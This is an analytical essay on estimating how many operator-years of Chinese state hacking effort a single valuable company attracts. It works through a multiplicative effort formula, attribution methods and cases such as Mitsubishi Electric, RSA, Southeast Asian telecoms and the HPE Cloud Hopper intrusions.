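# How much state hacking effort one high-value company can draw

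## Teams, operators and operator-years

State hacking is computer intrusion by a government's intelligence service or armed forces, or by private firms that work for them. Its usual purposes are to steal information, watch people and gain a foothold for later sabotage. Much of it is indiscriminate and takes little effort. Software scans the internet for machines with a known flaw, and the hackers sort through whatever it finds. But a few companies hold technology, data or access that a government badly wants, and its hackers return to them year after year, sometimes in several teams at once. Anyone defending such a company needs to know how many people are involved and for how long, because a defence that can stop one intruder working for a month may not stop twenty working for five years.

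Operators, who carry out an intrusion by hand, matter most in this count. Developers, analysts and managers support them. An operator-year is one operator working full time on one target for a year.

No intelligence service publishes such a figure, and victims cannot work it out from the evidence, because an intrusion leaves traces of machines and software (servers, malicious programs, login times) that don't show how many people were involved. The best-known attempt to estimate staff numbers from such traces ended in a dispute. The security company Mandiant (2013) described APT1, a hacking group it traced to the Chinese military, as "a single organization of operators". It had counted more than 1,000 servers and watched the group take 6.5 terabytes of data from one victim in ten months. From such evidence it estimated that APT1 could have hundreds or thousands of operatives, according to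 Dark Reading's *Chinese Military Tied To Major Cyberespionage Operation*. The Internet Governance Project, a university research group, replied that 20 to 30 people could set up and run everything Mandiant had documented. Mandiant's estimate is at least several times higher, perhaps a hundred times, and the servers and stolen files are consistent with both.

National totals do not show how much hacking effort any one target gets. Lin (2026), in *Joseph Lin Testimony*, repeats a former FBI director's statement that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of all other major nations combined, but that bears only on how many targets China can cover.

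### Who hacks for the Chinese state

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, has dozens of provincial and city bureaus, which run most of the country's foreign intelligence operations, including hacking. Until about 2016, the provincial bureaus answered to local party committees and cooperated poorly across regions. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, shows how reforms in 2016 and 2017 gave the ministry control of their staff and budgets, and infers that it can now direct joint operations between bureaus more easily. There is little direct evidence for this inference. If it is right, two bureaus inside the same company's network may be there by coincidence or on the ministry's orders, and the company will rarely be able to tell which.

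Hackers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have belonged to its Cyberspace Force since April 2024. Costello (2025) pieced together the force's structure in *The Cyberspace Force* from recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar material. It has five regional reconnaissance bases, roughly one per military theatre, and a Cyberspace Operations Base for offensive work, which has its own units for finding software flaws and building tools. PLA hackers were once notorious for commercial theft, but Costello finds that they have since turned to conventional intelligence targets and preparation for war. That makes the MSS more likely than the PLA to hack a technology company. Staff numbers for the force were hard to find.

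Private contractors do much of the MSS's hacking. *China's Covert Capabilities*, a study by the US security company SentinelOne, sorts them into tiers. Firms near the bottom, like i-Soon, live on low-paid contracts and subcontracts and try to sell what they have obtained. Shanghai Firetech, at the top, worked on specific tasks from officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau. It paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees, though a subsidiary in Chongqing was probably larger. Some MSS offices also run front companies.

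Contractors also work for more than one customer. An analyst quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes a competitive market of hackers for hire, driven by what the government wants to collect. According to a joint advisory by the FBI, NSA and CNMF, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Nanjing company behind the group QTFY deals with more than one MSS unit and with larger private firms. Former PLA members work in the group, and its hackers have bought and sold access to victims' networks. Uren (2026) notes in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the group's customers include both the MSS and the PLA.

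A company becomes a priority because it holds something the leadership has said it wants. Chinese hacking has long followed the technologies in the government's Five-Year Plans. *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, gives the example of a 2023 campaign that exploited a previously unknown flaw in an email security product and repeatedly hit organisations in semiconductors, public health and artificial intelligence, all sectors in the plan then in force. Regional MSS bureaus typically turn such priorities into collection requirements and pass them to contractors. Outsiders can't see how a particular firm is chosen within an industry, so they infer it from who gets hacked. Hmaidi (2023) warns in *Here to Stay* that a match between an attack and a government's known goals is the weakest ground for blaming that government.

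### From traces to named groups

Operators stay hidden, so investigators count groups of related activity instead. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described its procedure in detail. Its analysts begin with an activity cluster, which is usually two or more events that share a server, a malicious file, a method or a type of victim. For example, two banks finding the same malicious file within a short time would be enough to form a cluster. The analysts do not need to know who is responsible or how the whole attack worked.

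If the cluster persists, normally for at least six months, and closer study suggests a single actor, Unit 42 promotes it to a temporary threat group. A permanent name requires strong evidence from several sources about the adversary, its infrastructure, its tools and its victims. Mandiant, now part of Google, works in a similar way. Google Cloud explains that Mandiant's "uncategorized" clusters can grow, merge with others and eventually become named groups. Analysts have to judge how much overlap justifies a merger. Mandiant points out that if they require too much, defenders learn too late that two seemingly separate problems are the same one. A firm that requires more overlap will therefore report more groups from the same traces.

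Firms also see different victims. In July 2026 Google renamed several dozen groups, so that APT41, one of the most prolific Chinese groups, became SPIRE CASTLE, and Tick became TICK CASTLE. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) says that exact comparisons with other firms' groups are rarely possible, because no two organisations have the same view. According to *Operation Crimson Palace*, by the British security company Sophos, the clusters Sophos found inside a single organisation in Southeast Asia overlapped with six groups that other researchers had named. That overlap does not show that six teams were at work.

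The count can also err in the other direction. Hafnium, Microsoft's name for the hackers who exploited its Exchange email servers in early 2021, covered people at three or more companies. SentinelOne also thinks it very likely that one of those companies, Firetech, is behind other activity that analysts track under different names. Analysts name threats by their behaviour, which is a poor guide to who employs the hackers when, as Recorded Future reports, the same developers supply tools to several groups across the MSS and the PLA. An operator is a person, a cluster is a pattern in the evidence, a group is an analyst's judgement about one or more clusters, and a service is the customer. A service may be behind many groups, and a single contractor's team may work for two services.

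### A formula for effort

Effort on one target is the labour of every team that works on it, plus the support those teams draw on:

**Effort = sum over teams of (operators × share of their time × years) + tool development + analysis + human sources**

The first part comes out in operator-years. With the support added, the unit is the person-year.

Hacking operators can have a large support staff. APT1's included linguists, open-source researchers, malware writers and people who passed the stolen material to whoever had asked for it, according to Mandiant's account in Dark Reading. Other institutions do some of the support work. Recorded Future (2025) describes a research institute, almost certainly tied to the MSS, whose work probably reaches operational hackers through the ministry and its regional departments.

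Time spent developing a tool should count toward a target only in proportion to the tool's use on that target. If a developer spends a year finding a flaw, that adds a full person-year when the flaw is used against one company, but only about a day per company when it is used against 300. QTFY's scanning platform held more than 200 exploits and processed over two million tasks on a single day in 2024, so the effort per target must be close to nothing.

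Human sources are the hardest part of a hacking effort to see. Hafnium began to exploit the Exchange flaws in January 2021, the same month a Taiwanese researcher announced that he had found a serious vulnerability, later confirmed to be one of them. SentinelOne raises the possibility that the Shanghai bureau obtained his research through an insider at Microsoft or an operation against the researcher himself, then gave it to its contractors. If this conjecture is true, part of the labour behind the intrusion left no trace in any victim's network.

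An invented example shows how the first part of the formula behaves. Three teams of six operators each give 40 per cent of their time to one company for four years:

3 × 6 × 0.4 × 4 = 28.8 operator-years

If every operator-year also took a year of support, the total would be 57.6 person-years. The four inputs multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the operator-years to 57.6, and halving any one cuts them to 14.4. With all four doubled (six teams of twelve, 80 per cent of their time, eight years) the result is 460.8, and with all four halved it is 1.8. The errors will seldom all run in the same direction. If each input is off by a factor of two, and is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the result has a seven in eight chance of staying within a factor of four, between about 7 and 115. An outsider is unlikely to know every input to better than a factor of two, so estimates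 of this kind give little more than an order of magnitude.

Each operator can supply at most one operator-year per year, so the three teams in the example can supply at most 72 operator-years in four years. If they are really one team of six using three sets of tools, the maximum is 24, regardless of how many clusters investigators have counted.

Operator-years measure labour rather than what it achieves, and the amount achieved per operator-year is changing. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers used ARTEX, an AI-powered framework, in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. With such tools, twenty-nine operator-years may achieve much more than they did in 2015.

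### Effort against a company, effort through it, and success

In August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that Chinese hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the revised text described these bodies as targets, only some of which had been breached. The FBI, NSA and CNMF advisory on QTFY, the group involved, has 23 dated entries. Eight of them, including the one on the Senate, describe a scan followed by a failed attempt to get in. Failed attempts like these should count towards the total effort. Successful attacks can take little effort. One entry, for May 2024, describes the group using a single flaw and stealing data from over 300 organisations.

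Some of the labour hackers spend inside a company is aimed at other targets. At least two Chinese groups broke into Seektop, a Philippine software firm, between 2021 and 2023, and part of that activity involved tampering with its chat application. Recorded Future links the case to China's interest in the online gambling companies that used Seektop's software. Because Seektop was a route to those companies, counting all that labour as effort against Seektop would exaggerate how much anyone wanted its own secrets, although its defenders still faced the intruders.

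Hackers also approach a company through somebody else. *Follow the Smoke*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes how one China-linked cluster probed the company's systems in October 2024, while a separate operation broke into the firm that handled hardware logistics for its employees. SentinelOne found no compromise of its own network. If the second operation was meant to reach SentinelOne, it still counts as effort against SentinelOne, even though the break-in happened elsewhere.

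### Which evidence informs which input

| Evidence | Input it informs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found inside one victim | Number of teams | Clusters may split one team or hide several |
| Length of intrusions, and returns after eviction | Years | Access can sit idle, and the first entry may go unnoticed |
| Campaigns against security and software suppliers | Tool development; effort against or through a company | Many targets share the cost |
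| Court records and leaked company files | Operators per team, share of their time, pay | Skewed towards people who got caught or firms that leaked |
| Known operations of other states | The whole sum, support included | Few cases, from services with other habits |
| Expert estimates, such as RAND's scale of attackers' capacity | A check on the total | Judgement, not measurement |

The share of time is the input with the least evidence. An investigator can see when an intruder was active in one network but not what the same person did for the rest of the week. A contractor with several customers probably had other networks to work on.

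## Several Chinese groups found in one company

Investigators sometimes find more than one Chinese group in the same network. The number of groups helps in estimating the number of teams, which is one input in the formula for effort, but it is an unreliable measure of how badly China wants what is there. Three groups may be three teams, one team with three sets of tools, or one team that let two others in.

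### Mitsubishi Electric

The most complete corporate example is Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese maker of defence equipment, electronics and railway systems. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun traced break-ins there over about a decade to at least four groups with ties to China. Breached.Company's *In-Depth Article on Cyberattacks Against Mitsubishi Electric Corp* lists them as Tick, BlackTech, Aurora Panda and a group that used malware called Emdivi.

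Most of the public detail concerns a single break-in. In June 2019 the company found suspicious files on one of its servers in Japan. Jeong, relying on the Asahi's reporting, writes in *Mitsubishi Suffers Cyber Attack... Concerns Over Defense Information Leak* that the company then examined 120 PCs and 40 servers at its headquarters and main sites and found traces of unauthorised access. The newspaper broke the story in January 2020.

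The hackers probably started with one user account at an affiliate in China. From there, according to Dark Reading's *China-Based Cyber Espionage Group Reportedly Behind Breach at Mitsubishi Electric*, they reached most of the company's major facilities, including its head office, its sales headquarters and the headquarters of its electronic systems business. Cybersecurity Help's *Technical details of Japan’s next-gen missile possibly stolen via cyber attack* instead says they got in through software flaws on Mitsubishi Electric's own computers and through communications equipment at its Chinese affiliates. The two reports could describe one intrusion, if the hackers got the user account through that equipment, or two separate ones. The early press coverage that Security Affairs summarised blamed only Tick, while Cybersecurity Help also names BlackTech, but this difference doesn't establish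 whether there were one or two intrusions.

Ryall's *Japan's Mitsubishi Electric targeted in cyberattack blamed on Chinese hackers* reported that the company at first said the hackers had obtained no sensitive information. Journalists soon found that they had taken emails with the Defence Ministry and the Nuclear Regulation Authority and documents from joint projects with private firms, according to Army Technology. SC Magazine's *Mitsubishi Electric discloses June 2019 breach* also lists personal data on more than 8,000 current and former employees, as well as job applicants. The hackers may also have taken specifications for a new missile, probably covering its range, heat resistance and propulsion. Mitsubishi Electric had bid to build the prototype and lost, so the specifications were at least as valuable for what they revealed about the Japanese state's plans as for the company's own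 technology.

In November 2020, Mitsubishi Electric was checking the accounts of 8,653 business partners after another cyberattack, although it was supposed to have installed a better security system since the previous one. The Asahi Shimbun's *Mitsubishi Electric again falls victim to cyberattack* reports that bank details may have leaked. Either the same group was behind both attacks, which would extend its effort by years, or a different group was also targeting the company.

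It is unclear how much labour the four groups represent. They came over a decade, and no public evidence shows that all four were ever inside the company at the same time. Security Affairs notes that Tick has also targeted Japanese heavy industry, manufacturing and international relations since at least 2012, so its operators can have given Mitsubishi Electric only part of their time. The users of Emdivi are grouped together only because they used the same program, and since hackers pass programs around, they may not have been a single team.

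It is also unclear who the groups worked for. *A one-sided Affair* (2020), a study of Chinese and Japanese hacking available in ETH Zurich's research collection, lists the Emdivi group under the MSS but does not assign Tick to any agency. On that evidence, the four groups could belong to one service or several.

### Telecom companies in Southeast Asia

Better evidence of groups inside the same company at the same time comes from telecom operators in Southeast Asia. In 2021 the security company Cybereason found three clusters of activity in their networks. Its report *DeadRinger* connects the clusters, with varying confidence, to three known groups: Soft Cell, Naikon and Group-3390 (also called APT27 or Emissary Panda). A companion piece, *DeadRinger Reveals Pervasive Cyber Espionage Campaign*, describes them as separate actors operating in parallel.

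A count of three groups can exaggerate the effort, because they were not all active for the whole period. Group-3390 appears to have been active since 2017. Soft Cell was active from 2018 to early 2021, and Naikon only from the last quarter of 2020, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Three different Chinese APTs target telcos in Southeast Asia*. All three therefore overlapped for about six months at most in the activity Cybereason recorded. Counted to the middle of 2021, the dates allow up to 8.5 group-years (4.5 for Group-3390, 3.25 for Soft Cell and 0.75 for Naikon), compared with 13.5 if all three had been active throughout. That total also covers a campaign against several operators. In some cases all three groups were in the same network, but any one company probably drew much less than the total.

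Cybereason believes the hackers broke into the telecom companies to spy on selected customers, such as politicians, officials, law enforcement agencies, activists and other corporations. Because the hackers were using the companies to reach these other targets, their effort is weak evidence of how many groups would go after an operator's own secrets.

Press coverage overstated how certain it was who the groups worked for. SecurityWeek's *DeadRinger* describes all three as military groups. Cybereason thinks Naikon may have ties to a bureau of the PLA, but says only that the three groups operate in the Chinese government's interest. If Naikon did work for the PLA and either of the others for the MSS, two services were inside the same companies, possibly without knowing about each other.

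### Two groups inside RSA

RSA, an American security company, makes SecurID, a login key that tens of millions of employees used in 2011 to access their employers' networks. In March of that year, hackers stole information about SecurID. In October, RSA executives said at the company's London conference that two groups had carried out the theft together.

Cluley's *Security firm RSA blames nation state for attack on its servers* quotes RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, as saying, "There were two individual groups from one nation state, one supporting the other." One group was very visible and the other less so. eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011) reports that the two had not worked together before. RSA did not name the country, so this is not strictly a Chinese case. It is useful because corporate victims rarely state publicly that separate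 teams cooperated against them.

RSA based its conclusion about the two groups on "the methodology in the attack", Coviello said, according to SiliconANGLE's *RSA Blames “Nation State” and Tag-Team Hackers for Ides of March SecurID* (2011). RSA had more to go on than leftover files. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes an analyst, Todd Leetham, who spent days tracking the hackers while they were still in the network. Two styles of work, one loud and one quiet, would suggest two groups, but they would also fit a single team that used a noisy break-in to draw attention away from a careful one. The remark that the groups had never cooperated before counts somewhat against a single team, since it implies that somebody already knew both groups and had a record of their activity. But RSA also said it lacked the forensic evidence to attribute the attack,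 according to techpartner.news' *RSA attacked by two groups*. That makes it harder to see how RSA could be sure that both groups came from the same state.

The hackers later used what they had stolen to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to International Business Times' *SecurID maker says single nation behind data breach*. Here too, at least part of the hackers' work inside the company was aimed at another target.

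### How often investigators find several groups

Finding several groups in one network is fairly common. The best figures come from Mandiant, whose yearly *M-Trends* reports summarise the break-ins it investigates. Among those victims, the share with more than one distinct group rose from 15 per cent in 2019 to 29 per cent in 2020 (FireEye Mandiant, *M-Trends 2021*, 2021). It was 25 per cent in 2021 (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2022*, 2022) and 27 per cent in 2022 (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2023*, 2023), then fell to 17 per cent in 2023 (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2024*, 2024). Mandiant attributes the fall to the many cases that year in which hackers used zero-days (flaws the software's maker did not yet know of), and perhaps to defenders getting better at keeping additional intruders out. Because the share depends so much on the mix of cases, it is a poor measure of what governments want.

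These figures include criminal groups. Of the groups Mandiant came across in 2022, 48 per cent were after money, 18 per cent were spying, and 27 per cent had motives it could not determine. The share that spied was 10 per cent in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at 8 per cent for 2024 and 16 per cent for 2025.

As a crude estimate, suppose that every victim with several groups in 2022 had exactly two, drawn at random from that year's mix. Both would be espionage groups in about 3 per cent of those cases (0.18 × 0.18), or just under 1 per cent of all victims. If all the groups with unknown motives were espionage groups too, the figure would be about 5 per cent of all victims. Chinese pairs would be rarer still. The draw isn't actually random, because a company with secrets attracts more spies than one without. But several Chinese groups should almost never turn up at an ordinary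 victim by chance, so finding them at one company is notable.

An important exception arises when a flaw in widely used software becomes known, because many groups then use it against whoever has the software. Google saw at least four clusters that had probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business platform, before it was patched in April 2025. Six more followed after the patch, several of them suspected Chinese espionage clusters. Two or three of these could have broken into a company that was slow to update, without anyone in China having picked it out. After these break-ins, Mandiant saw the intruders only gain a foothold and look around, so each break-in took little labour.

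Investigators also miss groups. In one set of cases from 2021, a criminal group had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. While investigating this, Mandiant discovered two state-backed groups in the same networks. It might not have found them if the criminals had not broken in.

### Four explanations for several clusters

If an investigator has found three Chinese clusters in one network and has ruled out criminals and a shared software flaw, four main explanations remain. They imply quite different amounts of labour.

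The groups may work for rival services. The MSS and the PLA, or two provincial bureaus of the MSS, may each send a team after the same material. The teams would break in separately, steal some of the same files and perhaps get in each other's way. The structure of China's intelligence services makes this plausible, and Naikon's possible link to the PLA is slight evidence for it. But it is hard to prove from inside a network, because two teams with different habits may still work for the same agency.

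**Central tasking of parallel teams.** A central authority may have sent several teams and divided the work between them. The reforms of 2016 and 2017 that Schwarck describes should have made this easier within the MSS. If so, an investigator would expect the clusters to target different systems or subjects and avoid duplicating each other's work.

The case Sophos called Crimson Palace could be an example. Between March and December 2023, Sophos found at least three clusters of hacking activity in the network of one Southeast Asian organisation, which it named Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. It has high confidence that all three served Chinese state interests, but that could be true whether rival services or a single commander directed them.

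Crimson Palace is more informative about whether the clusters were distinct. Sophos compared their techniques and their login data, such as which part of the network a connection came from, the name of the connecting computer and which accounts the intruders used. Login data is better evidence than malware because groups share programs, while the computer name and the choice of stolen account depend on who is doing the work at the time. Even so, differences in login data don't prove that the clusters had different operators, since one operator can have two computers and a list of stolen accounts.

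Working hours can also help show whether two clusters are separate groups, though not who gave the orders. If someone is typing commands in both clusters at the same moments, week after week, there must be at least two operators. If the operators in each cluster work different hours or take different holidays, they may have different employers, although two shifts of one team would look much the same.

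The best recent evidence of one group handing access to another comes from the Japanese security company Trend Micro. *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* describes how a group Trend Micro calls Earth Estries breaks into a network and then installs the tools of another group, Earth Naga, better known as Flax Typhoon. Trend Micro saw this at a large mobile-phone retailer in the Asia-Pacific region in November 2024 and at a government agency in Southeast Asia in March 2025. In an earlier attempt in late 2023, Trend Micro's software blocked Earth Naga's tools during installation.

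In the government case, Earth Estries took over a web server inside the agency's network on 22 January 2025. By March its tools were on several other machines. From 18 March it tried several ways of installing ShadowPad, a backdoor (a program that gives hackers continuing access). On 27 March one copy arrived through a connection that Earth Estries' own backdoor had opened. That copy communicated with a server that Trend Micro links to Earth Naga.

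ShadowPad alone would have been weak evidence of collaboration, because several Chinese groups use it. Trend Micro therefore infers collaboration only when three conditions are met: there is no sign that one group hijacked the other's access, the new malware arrives in the same process or network session as the old, and the new malware or the server it connects to belongs to a different group. Trend Micro had noticed overlaps between the two groups' tools before and attributed them to a common supplier, which it calls a "digital quartermaster".

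It also distinguishes this kind of help from looser contact. Two groups that come in through the same vulnerable server have probably found the same flaw independently, while two that spread their malware through the same hacked supplier have probably talked to each other. In the closest form of cooperation, one group prepares a machine inside the network and lets the other work from it through ordinary cloud services, which makes the second group very hard to identify. Trend Micro thinks Unit 42 may have come across this when it saw the Chinese group Stately Taurus and an unidentified user of ShadowPad in a single network session. Unit 42 left open whether the two were cooperating or only sharing infrastructure.

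A team that is handed access can skip most of the reconnaissance, the break-in and the search for the right machines, so it has less work to do than a team that starts from outside. According to Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026), such collaboration also makes attacks faster and more complex. Trend Micro has seen few cases, though, and suspects that only a small circle of groups has such an arrangement. The company calls it unprecedented for one Chinese group to install another's tools inside a victim's network. If RSA's account of the 2011 attack is right, however, state teams were already cooperating in some form then.

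Criminals hand over access much more often than spies do, and figures about criminals are not evidence about spies. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, one cluster passed access to another in 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022. The median time before the transfer fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, which is too short to study a network. The group that breaks in now often delivers the other group's malware directly, so such a case can add a group to the count but almost no work to the first stage.

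Analysts often decide later that two groups were one. By 2020 Mandiant had tracked more than 2,400 groups and had merged or dropped about 500 of them. It merged another 202 in 2022 and 189 in 2023, about one merger for every four new groups. Most of these were thinly documented clusters, many of them criminal, and a cluster can merge with one seen at a different victim. The merger rate therefore doesn't give the odds that two clusters in one company are the same people, but it does show that a recent count based on clusters without established names is likely to shrink.

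Names also cause confusion between firms. Google does not currently consider its cluster UNC5221 to be the same group as Silk Typhoon, though many people treat the two names as interchangeable. A journalist who collects names from several firms' reports on one victim could easily count one group twice or merge two separate groups. Analysts can also mistake two groups for one inside a network, because they usually assign two pieces of malware to the same group when one launches the other. Trend Micro warns that this can hide a second team.

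In the invented example from the formula, each team had six operators who gave 40 per cent of their time, equal to 2.4 people working full-time, and the activity lasted four years.

| Explanation of three clusters | What would favour it | Operator-years in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rival services | Separate break-ins, the same files stolen twice | 28.8 |
| Central tasking | Separate targets inside the network, little duplication | 28.8 |
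| Access handed over (two teams join for the last year only) | One group's tools arriving through another's connection | 14.4 |
| One team, three names | The same accounts and computers, never active at the same moment | 9.6 |

The formula gives the same result for rivalry and central tasking because it counts labour regardless of who ordered it. The support behind the operators would differ, since rival services might each pay for their own tools and analysts, while teams under one command could share them. The difference is larger for a defender than it appears in the table, because teams under one command can pass on what they learn about the network, and one can keep working after the company has removed another.

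### From governments to companies

The organisation in Crimson Palace was a government body, as was one of the two victims in the hand-overs Trend Micro described. Some of the findings should still apply to any organisation. Login data can separate clusters in a company's network just as well as in a ministry's, and Trend Micro's other victim, a mobile-phone retailer, shows that hackers hand over access to company networks too.

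A ministry holds diplomatic, military and police information, which several Chinese agencies have their own reasons to want. Most companies hold a narrower range of secrets, so fewer agencies probably want them. Mitsubishi Electric is an exception because, like a ministry, it holds many kinds of sensitive information, including defence bids, correspondence with a nuclear regulator, and work on railways and power. The four groups found there are therefore a doubtful guide to how many would target a company that is valuable for one technology.

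None of the other corporate cases is a well-documented public example of several Chinese groups competing for one company's commercial technology. The hackers used the telecom operators to reach the operators' customers, and RSA to reach Lockheed Martin. Trend Micro lists two more telecom companies, one in the Asia-Pacific region and one in a NATO country, that Earth Estries and Earth Naga targeted separately in 2025. It describes these as compromises in a table but as attempts in the text. Either way, the motive may have been the same as in Southeast Asia.

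That is weaker evidence of absence than it seems, because companies don't always disclose break-ins. Mitsubishi Electric did not disclose its own until the press had reported it, and a firm with no duty to disclose might never do so. Mandiant's figures don't depend on victims going public, and they come mostly from outside government. Government bodies made up 9 per cent of its investigations in 2021 and 25 per cent in 2022, when extensive work for Ukraine raised the share. Mandiant found several groups in one network about as often in both years, so companies do get several intruders at once, but its figures don't show how often those intruders are all Chinese spies.

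### What a count adds to an estimate

At best, a count of hacking groups sets a minimum. If two clusters of activity use different accounts and computers, and both have someone at the keyboard at the same time, there are at least two operators. If one group then installs tools that report to another group's server, there are probably two teams. Few published counts for companies have evidence this good. A count also can't set a maximum, because some groups go unseen. Trend Micro suggests that certain groups that seem to have gone quiet in recent years may be working through access that others provide.

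A count of groups also doesn't show how many people are in each one or how much of their time they spend on the company. Groups differ too much for an average to help. One may be a handful of contractors with a dozen other victims, and another may be a military unit with its own developers.

Even with a count of the groups, estimates of the effort spent on Mitsubishi Electric vary widely. Suppose each of the four groups found there was equivalent to 2.4 full-time operators, like the team in the invented example. If all four were active there for the full ten years, they spent 96 operator-years on the company. If each stayed for one year, the total would be 9.6, and if the four names also covered only two teams, it would be 4.8. The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, with a factor of ten coming from how long each group stayed and a factor of two from whether the names covered four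 teams or two.

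## Intrusions that lasted years

Most of the uncertainty about Mitsubishi Electric came from not knowing how long each group had stayed. The dates of intrusions at some other companies are better known. Chinese hackers kept getting into the networks of the American computer company Hewlett Packard and its successor for about seven years, and they had access to the Dutch chip maker NXP for more than two. The formula for effort gives a high estimate for a long intrusion, but hackers who have access for years may use it on only a few days.

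### How long intrusions usually last

The standard measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being detected. In Mandiant's investigations, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025. The median is this low partly because many criminals reveal themselves. In 14 per cent of the 2025 cases, the attackers told the victim about the break-in, typically through a ransom note, after a median of seven days. Spies have no reason to do this, and the median for espionage was 122 days.

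Intrusions that went undetected for more than a year made up 6 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, down from 14 per cent in 2020. Only 0.2 per cent had lasted five years or more. None of the ransomware cases lasted over a year, so the long intrusions came from spies and others who wanted long-term access.

Google reports that hackers in one set of Chinese intrusions stayed undetected for much longer, 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes these break-ins at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing firms and technology companies. The hackers used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor they install on network equipment and servers that ordinary security software can't monitor. Google attributes the activity to UNC5221 and closely related groups, so the average probably covers more than one team.

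These hackers did not necessarily stay three times as long as other spies, because 393 days is an average and 122 is a median. A few very long intrusions can raise the average far above the median. For example, five intrusions lasting 60, 90, 122, 300 and 1,393 days have a median of 122 and an average of 393.

The intrusions may also have lasted longer than recorded. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, according to Mandiant, and some for 360. The record of how a BRICKSTORM intrusion began has often gone by the time someone discovers it, so investigators have to date it from the oldest surviving trace.

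Dwell time also ends at the first detection, so it leaves out everything the hackers do afterwards, which at Hewlett Packard was most of the intrusion.

### Why a long intrusion can be cheap

A backdoor needs no attention while nobody is using it. Suppose two operators each give a tenth of their time to one company for five years:

2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 operator-year

Twenty operators working full time for three months would put in five operator-years of labour. That is five times the labour of a five-year intrusion that took one operator-year, in a twentieth of the time.

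In the BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers typically did their hands-on work through one copy of the backdoor and left two or more other machines idle in reserve. They had set one copy to wait until a fixed date, months ahead, before contacting them. Until then, it would have prolonged the intrusion without taking up anyone's time.

Even important steps in an intrusion can be quick. In a log extract that Yoder and colleagues published, a hacker starts copying a server that controls employees' logins at 03:37 on 1 April 2025 and deletes the copy 28 minutes later. Finding the server and getting the right password will have taken longer, but a hacker who has done both can leave and come back weeks later.

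How long an intrusion lasts also depends on the victim. Mandiant investigated a suspected state group that stayed hidden in a company's network for several years. Some of the machines rarely restarted, and the company recorded little of its network traffic. The hackers had deleted their programs from disk and left them running in memory, which works only until the machine restarts. A more careful company might have caught the same group within weeks, after it had done nearly the same amount of work.

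The hackers' actions during an intrusion are better evidence of effort. Hands-on sessions on many separate dates show that somebody kept returning to the work. New tools after an eviction suggest that the hackers had developers to call on, or at least a stock of programs. Repeated re-entry shows that someone still wanted access after losing it. But each of these can take little effort. A hacker with a password that still works can return in an hour, and a new tool may be one that other teams already use elsewhere. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the hackers did these things and how much of the work they had to do from scratch.

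### Hewlett Packard and its customers

In the Cloud Hopper campaign, Chinese hackers broke into companies that run computer systems for other companies, then used those systems to reach the customers. The fullest account is *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation based on 30 interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents, court filings and intelligence briefings.

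Hewlett Packard first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. Outside experts then traced infections back to at least January 2010, so the intruders had gone undetected for at least two years. The company tracked them, strengthened its defences and tried to shut down all their known points of access at once, but they kept coming back for at least five years. In 2015 the company split, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) took over the business that served corporate customers. That year the FBI warned of infected computers that were communicating with an outside server, and HPE combined three separate investigations into one. In a late 2016 presentation, executives were told that the intruders had compromised up to 122 systems that HPE managed and 102 more that it was about to transfer to a new company, DXC.

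The hackers were clearly active at least some of the time. They took large amounts of data shortly before planned evictions, so they were either following the defenders' preparations or very lucky. They also repeatedly stole whole directories of login details, which let them pose as hundreds of employees. This made it easier to return after each eviction, because they could use any stolen passwords the company had missed.

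HPE also made it easier for the hackers. Two former employees told Reuters that in the case of Sabre, a travel-booking company, management only grudgingly gave its own investigators the access they needed and warned them not to tell Sabre everything. According to Computing, which cites the Wall Street Journal, HPE was so overrun that it gave customers the all-clear while hackers were getting back into their networks. So some hackers who seemed to return may never have completely left.

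Western officials told Reuters that several Chinese government-backed groups were involved. The best known was APT10, which US prosecutors say the MSS directed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Managed Service Providers and technology companies* (2018) links the campaign to the ministry's bureau in Tianjin. The intruders' behaviour inside customers' networks varied, which suggested to people who knew the operation that several teams with different skills and tasks were at work. One source said some resembled "drunken burglars", getting lost and seemingly taking files at random. Some teams may therefore have replaced others over the seven years.

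If two teams with the equivalent of 2.4 full-time operators each had worked on HPE and its predecessor throughout those seven years, they would have put in about 34 operator-years. That total would include work in customers' networks, and HPE had hundreds of customers. The Council on Foreign Relations counts more than 45 client companies among the victims, reached through eight service providers. Most of the operators' work was probably aimed at HPE's customers rather than at HPE itself.

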